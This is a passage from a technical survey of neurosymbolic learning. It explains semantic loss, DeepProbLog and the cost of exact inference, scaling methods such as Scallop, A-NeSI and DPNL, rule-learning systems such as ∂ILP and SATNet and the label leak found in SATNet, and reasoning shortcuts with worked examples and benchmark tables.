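Suppose a classifier has three separate yes-or-no outputs of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and exactly one must be true. The three valid assignments have probabilities 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054 and 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014. The penalty is the negative logarithm of their sum, 0.572, which is 0.56. If the outputs move to 0.95, 0.05 and 0.02, the sum rises to 0.888 and the penalty falls to 0.12. The calculation needs no label, so the network can also train on unlabelled images. Some labelled images are still necessary because the penalty is low for any confident choice, even a wrong one. *A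 Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* reports that adding this penalty to standard networks gave results at or near the best of the time on three image collections with few labels.

After training, the network runs without the penalty. Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging a model to comply with a rule and enforcing the rule. Training can trade the penalty off against other goals, and a low penalty on the training data does not guarantee compliance on new inputs. A driving network trained with a penalty could still output "red light" and "go" for the same image.

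This contradiction cannot occur if the rules remain in the system at test time, as they do when a concept extractor feeds an inference layer, because the inference layer computes the label from the symbols. The label can still be wrong if the symbols are wrong, so the system will go if the extractor misses the red light.

An inference layer keeps the rules after training and must run on every new input, whereas a penalty adds no computation once training is over. Marra and colleagues add that a rough signal that takes little computation is often enough for training, while certifying that an output obeys a rule may require much more.

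### DeepProbLog and its relatives

DeepProbLog keeps its rules at test time. It builds on ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities. For example, the burglar alarm program might give an earthquake a probability of 0.2, a burglary 0.1, and Mary hearing the alarm 0.5. These three facts can be true or false in eight combinations, called worlds. Mary calls in the three worlds where she hears the alarm and there is an earthquake, a burglary or both. Those worlds have probabilities 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, so the probability that Mary calls is 0.14.

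In DeepProbLog, a neural network supplies some of the probabilities in a logic program. *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (2021) describes how the system turns the program into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications, and feeds in the network's probabilities to get the answer. The system also computes the gradient of the result, which backpropagation passes to the network.

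For Mary's call, a suitable circuit is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14, which takes two multiplications and one addition instead of a list of eight worlds. The 0.8 restricts the burglary term to worlds without an earthquake, because adding 0.2 and 0.1 would count the worlds with both events twice. Programs called knowledge compilers find such non-overlapping forms, and exact systems spend most of their computation on this step.

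*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) notes that the semantic loss is limited to propositional logic, whereas DeepProbLog's rules can contain variables and relations. NeurASP (2020) similarly connects neural networks to answer set programming, a rule language in which one program can have several solutions. This suits puzzles and other problems stated as constraints.

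In a comparison by Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *DPNL*, DeepProbLog answered 91.0% of two-digit sums correctly after a short training run. Its exact calculation took about half a second per training example. With three-digit numbers, it did not finish within the time limit.

### Why exact inference is expensive

Adding two N-digit numbers, with one image per digit, involves 2N images and therefore 10²ᴺ possible assignments of digits. That is ten thousand for two-digit numbers and a hundred million for four-digit numbers. A 9 × 9 grid of handwritten digits has 10⁸¹ possible assignments.

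Exact weighted model counting probably has no general shortcut, because it is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P-hard"), meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. If each of n yes-or-no symbols has probability one half, every assignment has the same weight, 1/2ⁿ, and multiplying the formula's probability by 2ⁿ gives the number of assignments that satisfy it. Any method that could always compute the probability quickly could therefore also count solutions quickly. Even finding out whether a formula has one solution is a standard hard problem in computer science.

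Evaluating an arithmetic circuit takes time proportional to its size, but the circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula it is compiled from. Compilation may therefore run out of time or memory before training begins.

Some problems are easy even though the general case is hard. Addition can be done one column at a time, starting from the right. Each column depends on the earlier ones only through the carry, so the system can keep two running totals, one for a carry and one for no carry. Each column then involves 100 pairs of digits and two possible carries, or 200 cases, so two 100-digit numbers need about 20,000 cases instead of 10²⁰⁰ assignments. Sudoku has no such simple order because every cell belongs to a row, a column and a block that overlap with others.

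### Ways to reduce the cost

Scallop, a system from 2021, keeps only the k most probable proofs of an answer. With k = 2 in the example above, it would keep (1, 3) and (3, 1), give the sum 4 a probability of 0.24 instead of 0.33, and send no training signal in favour of (2, 2). The user chooses k, but the size of the error depends on how probable the discarded proofs were. DPLA*, a version of DeepProbLog, similarly searches for the most probable proofs first.

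A-NeSI, published in 2023, trains additional neural networks to approximate the probabilistic calculation. Running the rules on a given set of symbols is usually easy, so the system can generate as many training examples as it needs. Once trained, the networks give an answer in almost the same time for numbers of any length. However, they may learn the calculation badly, and A-NeSI gives no bound on the error.

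KLay keeps the calculation exact but rearranges arithmetic circuits so that graphics processors can evaluate many parts in parallel. Marra and colleagues point out that this does not make large circuits easier to build. The potential gains are still considerable, because graphics processors are designed for neural networks and handle logic poorly. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *REASON* that symbolic and probabilistic steps took 35% to 64% of the running time in six hybrid systems. Matrix multiplication reached 97% of the processor's possible throughput, while logic operations reached only 15%. Their chip design ran these workloads 12 to 50 times faster than existing graphics processors.

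DPNL, which builds on an approach described in *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025), searches through partial assignments instead of writing out the complete formula. After fixing some of the symbols, it uses a procedure called an oracle to check whether they already settle the answer. If the answer is certain or impossible, DPNL accepts or discards all the remaining combinations at once. Otherwise, it fixes another symbol. For example, suppose two two-digit numbers are labeled as adding up to 63. If their last digits are 8 and 6, the sum must end in 4, so DPNL can discard all hundred combinations of the first digits.

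Stopping the search early gives a range that is certain to contain the exact probability. For the two images with the label 4, suppose DPNL first examines every case where the first image is a 1. It accepts (1, 3), which has probability 0.12, and rejects (1, 1) and (1, 2), which total 0.28, so the exact probability must lie between 0.12 and 0.72. Examining the cases where the first image is a 3 narrows this to between 0.24 and 0.54, and the remaining cases give exactly 0.33.

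Valentin and colleagues compared these systems on digit sums with similar training settings. Each entry gives the accuracy on test sums and the reasoning time per training example, and a dash means that the system exceeded the time limit:

| System | Two digits per number | Three digits | Four digits | Eight digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, exact | 91.0%, 0.48 s | – | – | – |
| Scallop, top-k | 82.6%, 0.02 s | 75.2%, 0.95 s | – | – |
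| DPLA* | 89.5%, 0.03 s | 83.7%, 0.12 s | – | – |
| A-NeSI, best variant at four digits | 89.5%, 0.02 s | 77.1%, 0.02 s | 65.8%, 0.03 s | 70.2%, 0.03 s |
| DPNL, exact | 91.0%, 0.03 s | 87.4%, 0.48 s | 83.2%, 6.1 s | – |
| DPNL, stopped early | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 86.4%, 0.03 s | 82.7%, 0.27 s | 72.3%, 1.9 s |

DPNL is 16 times as fast as DeepProbLog on two-digit numbers, but its exact version becomes 13 to 16 times slower with each additional digit. Better pruning has raised the limit by two digits, but the growth is still exponential. At eight digits, the version that stops early had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across runs, compared with 3 for A-NeSI.

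The comparison also understates A-NeSI's performance because the training runs were short. Its reported results after 100 passes through the training data were 96.0% for two digits and 92.6% for four. The eight-digit results come from longer training, so they are not comparable with the columns to their left.

In a test on leaf images, each system predicted the leaf's margin, shape and texture, and a fixed decision tree derived the species. Although these features have only 120 possible combinations, DeepProbLog took over an hour and reached 43% accuracy. Exact Scallop took 56 minutes and reached 77%, and DPNL took 10 minutes and reached 81%. On such a small problem, the differences in running time must come largely from how the systems are built.

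Visual Sudoku is harder. The input is a grid of handwritten digits, and the only label is whether the completed grid is valid, so guessing scores 50%. On 4 × 4 grids, exact DPNL scored 91.2% after about 45 minutes of training, and the version that stops early scored 89.0% after 5 minutes. On 9 × 9 grids, the exact version ran out of time. The version that stops early scored 75.7%, against 72.3% for A-NeSI, when both started from a pretrained digit reader.

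Stopping too early can prevent learning. On 4 × 4 grids, DPNL reached 53% accuracy, barely above chance, with a limit of 0.06 seconds per example, and 88% with a limit of 0.08 seconds. Longer limits brought little further improvement. Users therefore have to find the threshold for each task by experiment.

### Learning without differentiating the rules

Marra and colleagues call it a misconception that the symbolic part must be differentiable, as much of this work assumed. In the weighted sum, the rules determine only which assignments to include, and this needs no gradient. The gradient comes from the probabilities, which the network supplies. DPNL's oracle can therefore be an ordinary program or a logic solver.

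*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) completely separates symbolic inference from network training. It follows expectation maximisation, a statistical procedure for learning when part of the data is hidden. The symbolic part computes the probability of each symbol given the network's predictions and the correct label. The network then trains on these probabilities as if they were labels.

For the first image in the example, the network predicted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the label 4 changes these probabilities to 0.36, 0.27 and 0.36. The network learns to match the corrected values. Seibt and colleagues prove that, if the inference is exact, this gives the network the same gradient as differentiating through the rules, which in the example is the difference between the two sets of values. Abductive learning also corrects the network's symbols to fit the label and the rules, but it does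 so by logical abduction, reasoning back from a conclusion to facts that would explain it. It may use the network's probabilities to choose which symbols to correct, but the reasoning itself is not probabilistic.

For digit sums, Seibt and colleagues used belief propagation, an algorithm that passes partial results between neighbouring parts of a problem. It is exact for addition, because columns and carries form a simple chain of dependencies. The table compares training by differentiating through the algorithm with training on the corrected values. The last row applies the formula for accumulated errors to a reader that gets 99% of digits right:

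| | 4 digits per number | 15 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiating through the inference | 92.2%, 2.2 min | 72.8%, 7.9 min | 11.6%, 36.3 min |
| Training on corrected values | 92.5%, 1.3 min | 74.9%, 2.0 min | 9.2%, 8.5 min |
| Limit for a 99% digit reader | 92.3% | 74.0% | 13.4% |

The two methods are about equally accurate, as the proof predicts, and the remaining errors are roughly what a digit classifier with 99% accuracy would produce. At 100 digits, training on corrected values was more than four times as fast and reduced peak memory from 91 to 36 gigabytes.

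Seibt and colleagues also tried using only the single most probable assignment that fits the label, instead of all of them. Average accuracy at four digits fell to 33%, with very large differences between runs, and at 100 digits it was zero. An early wrong guess becomes a training label, and the network then learns to repeat it.

The choice of inference method matters as much as before. Belief propagation is only approximate on Sudoku because the constraints overlap. With it, the network scored 89.7% on 4 × 4 grids but learned nothing on 9 × 9 grids. A sampling method that weights random guesses by how many constraints they satisfy scored 53.3% on the 9 × 9 grids.

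The same sampling method did better at finding the path with the lowest total weight across images of a landscape. On 12 × 12 grids it reached 98.8% after 7 minutes of training, while A-NeSI reached 99.0% after more than 7 hours. On 30 × 30 grids its average was 69.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. I-MLE, a 2021 method that estimates a learning signal by repeatedly calling a solver on slightly altered inputs, reached 93.4% on the large grids in just under four hours.

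## Learning the missing rules from data, 2017–2021

In NS-VQA, DeepProbLog and similar systems, a network learns to recognise symbols and a programmer writes the rules. For many tasks nobody has a complete set of rules, and the developers of MYCIN had to collect theirs piece by piece. From 2017, several groups tried to build hybrid systems that learn the rules from examples.

They drew on inductive logic programming, a field of symbolic AI that dates from around 1990. Its programs take facts, positive examples and negative examples, and search for rules that derive all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Suppose the facts say which number is zero and which number follows which, and the examples say that 0, 2, 4 and 6 are even and that 1, 3 and 5 are not. One solution has three rules:

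- X is even if X is zero.
- X is even if Y is even and X is two more than Y.
- X is two more than Y if X follows Z and Z follows Y.

The program invented the predicate "two more than" to define even numbers. The learned rules are readable and work for numbers of any size, but the method is brittle. If 3 is mislabeled as even, the intended rules no longer fit the examples, and the search rejects them. The method also needs symbols as input, so it cannot learn directly from images.

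### Neural theorem provers

Ordinary backward chaining fails when two symbols differ in name but not in meaning. Suppose a knowledge base contains the facts that Abe is the father of Homer and that Homer is a parent of Bart. Under one rule, X is the grandfather of Y if X is the father of Z and Z is a parent of Y. Backward chaining still cannot prove that Abe is the "grandpa" of Bart, because no rule has "grandpa" in its conclusion.

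*End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) replaced the test for identical names with a measure of similarity. Its neural theorem prover represents every relation and every individual as a vector. A match between two vectors a distance d apart scores e^(−d), so identical vectors score 1, a distance of 0.1 scores 0.90 and a distance of 2 scores 0.14. Variables still work as in ordinary logic, so if X is matched to Abe, it stands for Abe throughout the proof.

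A proof's score is the score of its weakest match. If "grandpa" and "grandfather" are 0.1 apart and everything else matches exactly, the proof about Abe and Bart scores 0.90. The prover tries all proofs up to a fixed depth and returns the highest score. Training moves the vectors so that known facts score high and altered copies of them, such as the same fact with a different person, score low. The system hides each known fact while the prover tries to prove it, because otherwise the prover could match the fact to itself and would learn nothing.

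To learn rules, the prover needs templates with blanks, such as "X has relation 1 to Y if X has relation 2 to Z and Z has relation 3 to Y". Each blank has its own vector, which training adjusts like the others. After training, the prover fills each blank with the named relation whose vector is nearest, and uses the similarity score of the worst match as its confidence in the rule. This score measures how well the names fit the blanks, not how often the rule is true.

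Rocktäschel and Riedel tested the prover on facts about 244 countries. They removed some of the facts and had the prover work out which region a country belongs to. In the hardest version, it learned, with a confidence of 0.32, that X is in region Y if X borders Z, Z borders W and W is in Y. They gave it a template with exactly this chain of three conditions only for this version.

They compared the prover with ComplEx, a network that scores each possible fact directly from vectors, without rules. Alone, the prover did better than ComplEx on only two of the tests. They then trained the two together on shared vectors and reported that the combined system beat ComplEx on three of four knowledge bases. The advantage is clear for the countries and for a set of medical terms. On the other two sets, about family relationships and nations, the result depends on the measure. The combined system scored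 0.01 lower on both by the usual measure, which averages 1/rank of the correct fact.

### Why the proof search explodes

Ordinary backward chaining is fast because it drops a line of proof as soon as two names differ. In a neural theorem prover, every name matches every other name to some degree, so hardly any line of proof fails. Rocktäschel and Riedel describe a rule with two conditions and a knowledge base of 1,000 facts. The prover compares the first condition with all 1,000 facts and, for each one, compares the second condition with all 1,000 again. That makes a million proofs for one rule and one question, and a third condition would make it a billion. Only the best proof counts, so just one of the million provides a learning signal.

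Their remedy was to keep only the K best matches for the first condition. A poor first match caps the score of the whole proof, so it rarely leads to the best one, but it can if the better matches fail on the second condition. In *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale* (2018), Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues found that the full search was infeasible even for small knowledge bases. They report that following only the highest-scoring proofs gives an accurate approximation and makes larger knowledge bases practical. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020) instead trained the prover to choose which rules to try for a given question.

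### Differentiable inductive logic programming

In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) used forward chaining instead. Their system, ∂ILP, generates many candidate rules in advance and learns a weight for each combination of them.

Suppose the system knows who is a parent of whom among four people and has examples of who is and who isn't an ancestor of whom. Two rules will define "ancestor", and a person sets up a template for each. One template allows only the variables X and Y and only the given relation "parent". The other allows an extra variable, Z, and requires "ancestor" itself to appear among the conditions. The system writes out every rule that fits and drops those that are circular or duplicates. This leaves 8 rules for the simpler template and 58 for the other, which makes 464 possible pairs. One pair is the right definition:

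- X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y.
- X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is an ancestor of Y.

Softmax turns the weights of the 464 pairs into probabilities. At each step of forward chaining, the system applies every pair to the current truth values and averages the conclusions, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose Ann is a parent of Ben, and the pairs that can derive "Ann is an ancestor of Ben" from this have a total probability of 0.7. After one step, the statement has the value 0.7. The next step derives it again, and the system combines the two values as a + b − ab, which gives 0.91. A third step gives 0.97. Training compares the final values with the examples and shifts the weights towards pairs that lead to the right conclusions. A person can then read off the rules with the highest probabilities.

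These rules contain only variables, never particular people or numbers, so they also apply to new cases. Evans and Grefenstette write that the system is "doomed to generalise". They trained it to recognise multiples of three, part of the children's counting game Fizz-Buzz, using only the numbers 0 to 6, and the rules it found are correct for every number. An ordinary neural network trained on Fizz-Buzz with the integers from 100 to 1,024 failed on numbers below 100.

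∂ILP solved all 20 of the small problems in the main test. Metagol, a leading symbolic program, solved 17 and ran out of time on the other three. On 15 of the problems, more than 90% of ∂ILP's runs succeeded. But training can get stuck with unlucky starting weights, and on multiples of three only 10% of 200 runs found correct rules. Evans and Grefenstette argue that this matters little, because the run that best fits the training examples can be expected to generalise.

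To test how well the system tolerates errors, they relabelled a share of the positive examples as negative and a share of the negative examples as positive. With 5% of the examples mislabelled, the error on new cases stayed at zero on all six problems. With 10%, it was still zero on four and was 0.005 and 0.065 on the other two. With 20%, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.171, and with 30% it reached 0.425 on one problem. The system tolerates a few wrong labels and then gets worse gradually, whereas a single wrong label can make a purely symbolic learner fail.

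∂ILP can also take its input from a digit reader. In one experiment, Evans and Grefenstette trained ∂ILP on pairs of digit images, each labelled with whether the left digit was smaller than the right. It still learned the rule in many runs when the training data left out 70% of the possible digit pairs, while an ordinary network did worse as more pairs were left out. However, they had trained the digit reader in advance on labelled digits and kept it fixed.

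In a further, preliminary experiment, the system had to learn which image stands for which number. On the task of recognising the number before a given one, it misread every digit n as 9 − n but still answered correctly. This reversal turned counting backwards into counting forwards, so the system could use the relation "follows", which it already had.

### Limits on rule size and memory

Every rule in ∂ILP has exactly two conditions, and a predicate can take at most two arguments. In principle, a longer rule can always be split using invented predicates, but each invented predicate needs its own templates and adds more candidate rules. The limit on arguments excludes some problems, such as a chess strategy task that Metagol can solve.

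The system limits the number of arguments to save memory, because it stores a truth value for every possible statement, for every pair of rules and every step of inference. With three steps, Evans and Grefenstette's formulas give about 276,000 numbers for the four people in the ancestor example and about 2.8 billion for a hundred people, which takes about ten thousand times as much memory. They did not test the system on the standard large data sets of their field.

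### Abductive learning

In *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (2019), Wang-Zhou Dai, Qiuling Xu, Yang Yu and Zhi-Hua Zhou set a task in which neither the symbols nor the rules are known. Each example is a row of images that form an equation using 0, 1, a plus sign and an equals sign, and it is labelled only as correct or incorrect. The system must learn which symbol each image shows and what the plus sign does, since 1 plus 1 could be 10, as in binary addition, or something else.

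The system works in a loop:

1. A neural network reads every image as one of the four symbols. At first it makes many mistakes.
2. A logic program looks for a definition of "plus" under which all the equations labelled correct come out right. Usually there is none.
3. The system marks some of the readings as doubtful and looks for new values, together with a definition of "plus", that explain as many of the equations as possible.
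4. The network trains on the revised readings as if they were labels, and the loop starts again.

Suppose the network reads two correct equations as 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 1 = 0. No definition of "plus" fits both, so at least one reading is wrong. The two agree if the last image of the second equation is really a 1, or if its third image is really a 0, which makes the equation 0 + 0 = 0. The other equations help decide between these revisions, because a wrong one will usually conflict with them.

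A row of seven images has 4⁷, or 16,384, possible readings, and ten rows have about 10⁴². Dai and colleagues therefore used a search procedure to guess which readings to revise instead of trying them all. Their system learned from short equations and judged longer ones more accurately than the neural networks they compared it with. The logic program already contained the form of an equation and the method of calculating digit by digit, so the system had only a small table to fill in.

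### SATNet and visual Sudoku

SATNet appeared to need much less help. Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019) presented it as a network layer that learns logical constraints from examples, without templates, and can be trained together with an image recogniser. The paper received an honourable mention for best paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

SATNet builds on the MAXSAT problem, in which the aim is to assign true or false to a set of variables so that as many clauses as possible are satisfied. A clause might be "cell 1 is not a 5 or cell 2 is not a 5", and a person who knows the rules of Sudoku could write them as such clauses. SATNet instead uses solved puzzles to learn a table of numbers that determine how each variable enters each clause.

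SATNet uses a smooth version of the problem, in which each variable becomes an arrow of length one. The angle between this arrow and a fixed "truth" arrow gives the probability that the variable is true, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, one half if they are at right angles and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The layer keeps the arrows for the known variables fixed and turns the others, one at a time, to the direction that best satisfies the clauses, until they stop changing. Wang and colleagues derived the gradient of the final directions, so training can use errors in the answer to adjust both the clauses and the network that supplies the input.

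A Sudoku grid has 81 cells with nine possible digits each, which makes 729 variables. After training on 9,000 puzzles given as numbers, SATNet solved 98.3% of new ones. The visual version replaced the numbers with images of handwritten digits and put a digit reader in front of the SATNet layer. On this version, SATNet solved 63.2% of puzzles, while an ordinary network solved none. Wang and colleagues estimated the best possible result at 74.8%, the chance that a reader with 99.2% accuracy correctly reads all of the roughly 36 given digits in an average puzzle. SATNet seemed to have learned to read digits and play Sudoku at the same time, from only pictures of puzzles and their solutions.

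### How the labels leaked

In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020) examined the published code and found that the training procedure had given the digit reader the correct digits. The layer's output covered all 81 cells, including those already filled in, and training compared every cell with the solution.

This is harmless when the puzzle consists of numbers, because the given cells pass through the layer unchanged and always agree with the solution, so they contribute no error. In the visual version, the given cells contain the digit classifier's guesses. These also pass through unchanged, so comparing them with the solution gives the classifier the correct label for each image. The training therefore included concept supervision, although it appeared to be end-to-end.

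Chang and colleagues corrected this by leaving the given cells out of the comparison, and repeated both experiments with ten different random starts:

| Puzzles solved in the test | Original training | Given cells left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku with numbers | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Sudoku with images | 11.9% | 0% |

Without the leaked labels, the digit reader never did better than chance, and the system solved no visual puzzles, not even those it had trained on. The result with numbers still stands, so SATNet can learn Sudoku's constraints when given correct symbols.

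Even with the leak, eight of the ten runs failed completely, which is why the average is so far below the published 63.2%. In the two that worked, the system solved no puzzles and did not begin to learn Sudoku until the reader had learned the digits. Chang and colleagues conclude that anyone who has the digit labels would do better to train a reader separately.

They also devised a much easier test. The input is one digit image, and SATNet only has to learn how ten input variables match up with ten output variables. An ordinary digit classifier gets about 99% on the same images. Several versions of SATNet did no better than guessing, and adding auxiliary variables, which should make the layer more flexible, could stop it from learning at all. With careful tuning, including a lower learning rate for the network that reads the digit than for the logic layer, SATNet reached 99%. So passing gradients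 through the rules is not enough to ensure that a system finds the right symbols, even in a simple case.

### Learning the digits and the rules together

In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) repaired SATNet with a three-stage method that did not restore the labels. They removed the digits of the given cells from the training solutions so that no labels could leak.

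In the first stage, a network called InfoGAN sorts the digit images into nine groups by appearance. It puts about 95% of the images with others of the same digit, but it does not identify which digit each group represents. A digit reader then learns to assign images to these groups.

The next stage matches groups to digits. There are 362,880 possible matchings, and the only evidence is whether the completed puzzles are right. Sudoku makes the search easier because its rules treat all digits alike, so a solved grid stays valid if every 3 is swapped with every 7. SATNet can therefore start learning the rules from the unnamed groups, while a special error measure, which compares its output with the solutions, is used to identify the digit each group represents. Once the matching is clear, the system holds it fixed and trains the reader and the rules together in the usual way.

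The last stage is optional. It adds a "proofreading" layer between the reader and SATNet, which slightly improves the results.

Topan and colleagues raised the share of visual puzzles solved from 0% to 64.8%, about the same as originally claimed. The joint training must have contributed a good deal, because a digit reader with 95% accuracy would get all 36 given digits right in only about 16% of puzzles.

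The repair depends on handwritten digits forming visible groups that match the symbols in the rules. InfoGAN also sorts digits by thickness and slant, and a person has to know that shape is the property that matters and that there are nine groups. Topan and colleagues also point out that if a system needs labels for its symbols anyway, there is less reason to use a differentiable layer, since other programs that learn constraints from symbolic data do better than SATNet. Marconato and colleagues count both SATNet papers among the early reports of reasoning shortcuts, in which a system reaches correct answers through wrong symbols.

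### Templates and vocabularies in place of rules

All of these systems learn something that a programmer would otherwise have to write, but each needs other things written down first:

| System | What it learns | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Neural theorem prover | Which relations fill the blanks in a rule | Named relations, the form of each rule, the maximum length of a proof |
| ∂ILP | Which candidate rules to use | Predicates, a template for each rule, the number of invented predicates |
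| Abductive learning | The meaning of the images and the definition of "plus" | The four symbols, the form of an equation, the method of calculation |
| SATNet with the repair | The constraints and the match between groups and digits | The 729 variables, the maximum number of clauses, the nine groups |

Writing a template takes less work than writing the rules, and the person writing it doesn't need to know the right rules in advance. But a template that is too narrow excludes the right rule, as one without the chain of three conditions would have done in the countries test. A template that is too broad produces more candidate rules than the system can handle. Evans and Grefenstette call the need for templates "the key weakness" of their own and similar systems. They tried to avoid writing templates by hand by trying all possible templates, starting with the simplest, which took a large cluster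 of computers.

Later systems have reduced this dependence. *ANDRE* (2026) has no rule templates. It learns whether a rule should include each available predicate, its negation or neither, and extra penalties during training push the result towards a valid rule. It still chooses from a supplied list of predicates.

Invented predicates do not remove this limit, because ∂ILP builds them from existing ones, as it built "two more than" from "follows". A rule learner for the traffic task with symbols only for red lights, green lights and pedestrians could learn that a car must stop for a pedestrian, but not that a police officer may wave cars through a red light, however many such scenes the training data contains.

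## Reasoning shortcuts, or right answers from wrong symbols, 2020–2026

Writing a system's rules by hand removes the risk that it will learn the wrong ones, but does not ensure that the network's symbols mean what the rules assume. A hybrid system can have correct rules, error-free training data and perfect accuracy on the labels while its "red light" output responds to something else. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) called this a reasoning shortcut, in which the symbols have the wrong meanings but the rules still produce correct labels from them.

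The problem had appeared earlier, when ∂ILP misread every digit n as 9 − n and still answered correctly. In 2020 Chang and colleagues showed that SATNet's digit reader had depended on leaked labels. In logic programming, a symbol means what its author intends because a person also enters the facts. In a hybrid system the network supplies the facts, and training rewards it only for correct final answers. In an example from the overview by Marconato and colleagues, a programmer declares ten outputs for the left digit of a sum and ten for the right. The network may use the first ten for the right digit, and training does not correct this because addition gives the same result in either order.

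### Pedestrians, red lights and an ambulance

Under the traffic rule, the car stops if there is a pedestrian or a red light, so swapping the two symbols doesn't change the decision. If the extractor labels pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians, the car still stops in exactly the right scenes, and the training error is zero.

Marconato and colleagues then put the same extractor into an ambulance. On an emergency call, an ambulance may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. The new rule is correct, and the images are of the same kind as before:

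| In the scene | Symbols the extractor reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance on a call | Correct for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The ambulance waits at empty crossings and drives toward pedestrians. If the extractor instead outputs "red light" for either object and never outputs "pedestrian", the ordinary car still makes no mistakes, but the ambulance drives on in both scenes that contain a pedestrian.

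### Shortcuts in trained systems

Hybrid systems do learn such assignments. The tests in Marconato and colleagues' 2023 work include MNIST-EvenOdd, a digit-sum task with only eight pairs of digits in its training data. Four pairs combine even digits (0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8) and four combine odd digits (1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9).

Suppose that one digit reader processes every image and reads a 6 as some digit b. To get 0 + 6 = 6 right, it must read a 0 as 6 − b. To get the other sums right, it must read a 4 as 10 − b, an 8 as 2 + b and a 2 as 8 − b. All of these lie between 0 and 9 when b is between 1 and 6, so six readings of the even digits get every sum right. With b = 1, the reader takes 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 for 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and the sums are still 6, 10, 10 and 12.

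The odd digits also allow six readings, so there are 36 combinations, and 35 of them are wrong. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) found the same 35 by exhaustive search in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. DeepProbLog learned a shortcut of this kind when Marconato and colleagues trained it on a similar small set of sums.

The evidence from real images comes from BDD-OIA, the dashboard videos behind the traffic task, where the rules derive four driving actions from 21 symbols. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog once with labels for the actions only and once with labels for the symbols as well. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of the system's detections that are real with the share of real cases that it detects:

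| Labels used in training | F1 score for actions | F1 score for symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Actions and symbols | 68.2% | 60.5% |

Without symbol labels, the system chose actions slightly better but recognised symbols much worse. The 21-point gap between the two symbol scores shows that the network could have learned better symbols from these videos, but the action labels did not require it to. Even with symbol labels, the system scored only 60.5% on symbols, because street scenes are hard to recognise and some of the 21 symbols are rare.

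The action labels also carry little information about the symbols. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found that under the BDD-OIA rules, one of the 21 symbols, "road clear", follows from four of the others. The remaining 20 yes-or-no symbols have 1,048,576 combinations, while the four yes-or-no actions have at most 16. On average, at least 65,536 combinations of symbols therefore lead to the same actions.

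### Counting the wrong maps

To count shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues disregard the images and look only at how symbols change on their way through the network. Let g be the true combination of symbols in a scene, for example "pedestrian, no red light". The extractor turns it into a learned combination α(g), for example "no pedestrian, red light". The function α is the map from true to learned symbols, and for a perfect extractor α(g) = g. Let β be the function that applies the rules to a combination of symbols and returns the label. A map α is a shortcut if it meets two conditions:

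- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data, so that every label is correct.
- α(g) ≠ g for at least one combination g.

The counting theorem goes through all the maps the extractor could learn and counts those that keep every label correct:

Number of shortcuts = Σ [β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

The sum runs over the maps α, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The final −1 removes the correct map, so any count above zero means shortcuts exist. The original 2023 theorem counted the correct map, so its threshold was one.

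The smallest useful example is XOR, a rule on two bits whose label is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. There are four pairs of bits, and a map may send each of them to any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 maps. To keep the labels correct, a map must send each pair to a pair with the same label:

| True pair | Label | Pairs it may become |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
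| 1, 1 | 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |

Each of the four pairs can map to either of two pairs that give the same label, so 2⁴ = 16 maps keep every label correct. One of them is the correct map, and the other 15 are shortcuts. In one shortcut, both pairs of equal bits become (0, 0) and both pairs of different bits become (0, 1). The network's output then encodes only whether the bits differ, which is the label itself, so the XOR rule contributes nothing.

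This count assumes that the network looks at both bits together. If the same extractor reads each bit separately, it can only read 0 and 1 correctly, swap them, always output 0 or always output 1. The last two make every pair look equal, so they get the label wrong whenever the bits differ. Swapping preserves every label, because two bits differ exactly when their opposites differ, which makes it the only remaining shortcut.

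With an unrestricted extractor, a map can send each of the M combinations of symbols that share a label to any of those M. Each label therefore multiplies the number of maps that give perfect labels by M^M. In the traffic task with three symbols, two combinations lead to "go" and six to "stop". If all eight occur in training, 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624 maps give perfect labels, and only one of them is correct. For sums of two digits, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps give perfect labels.

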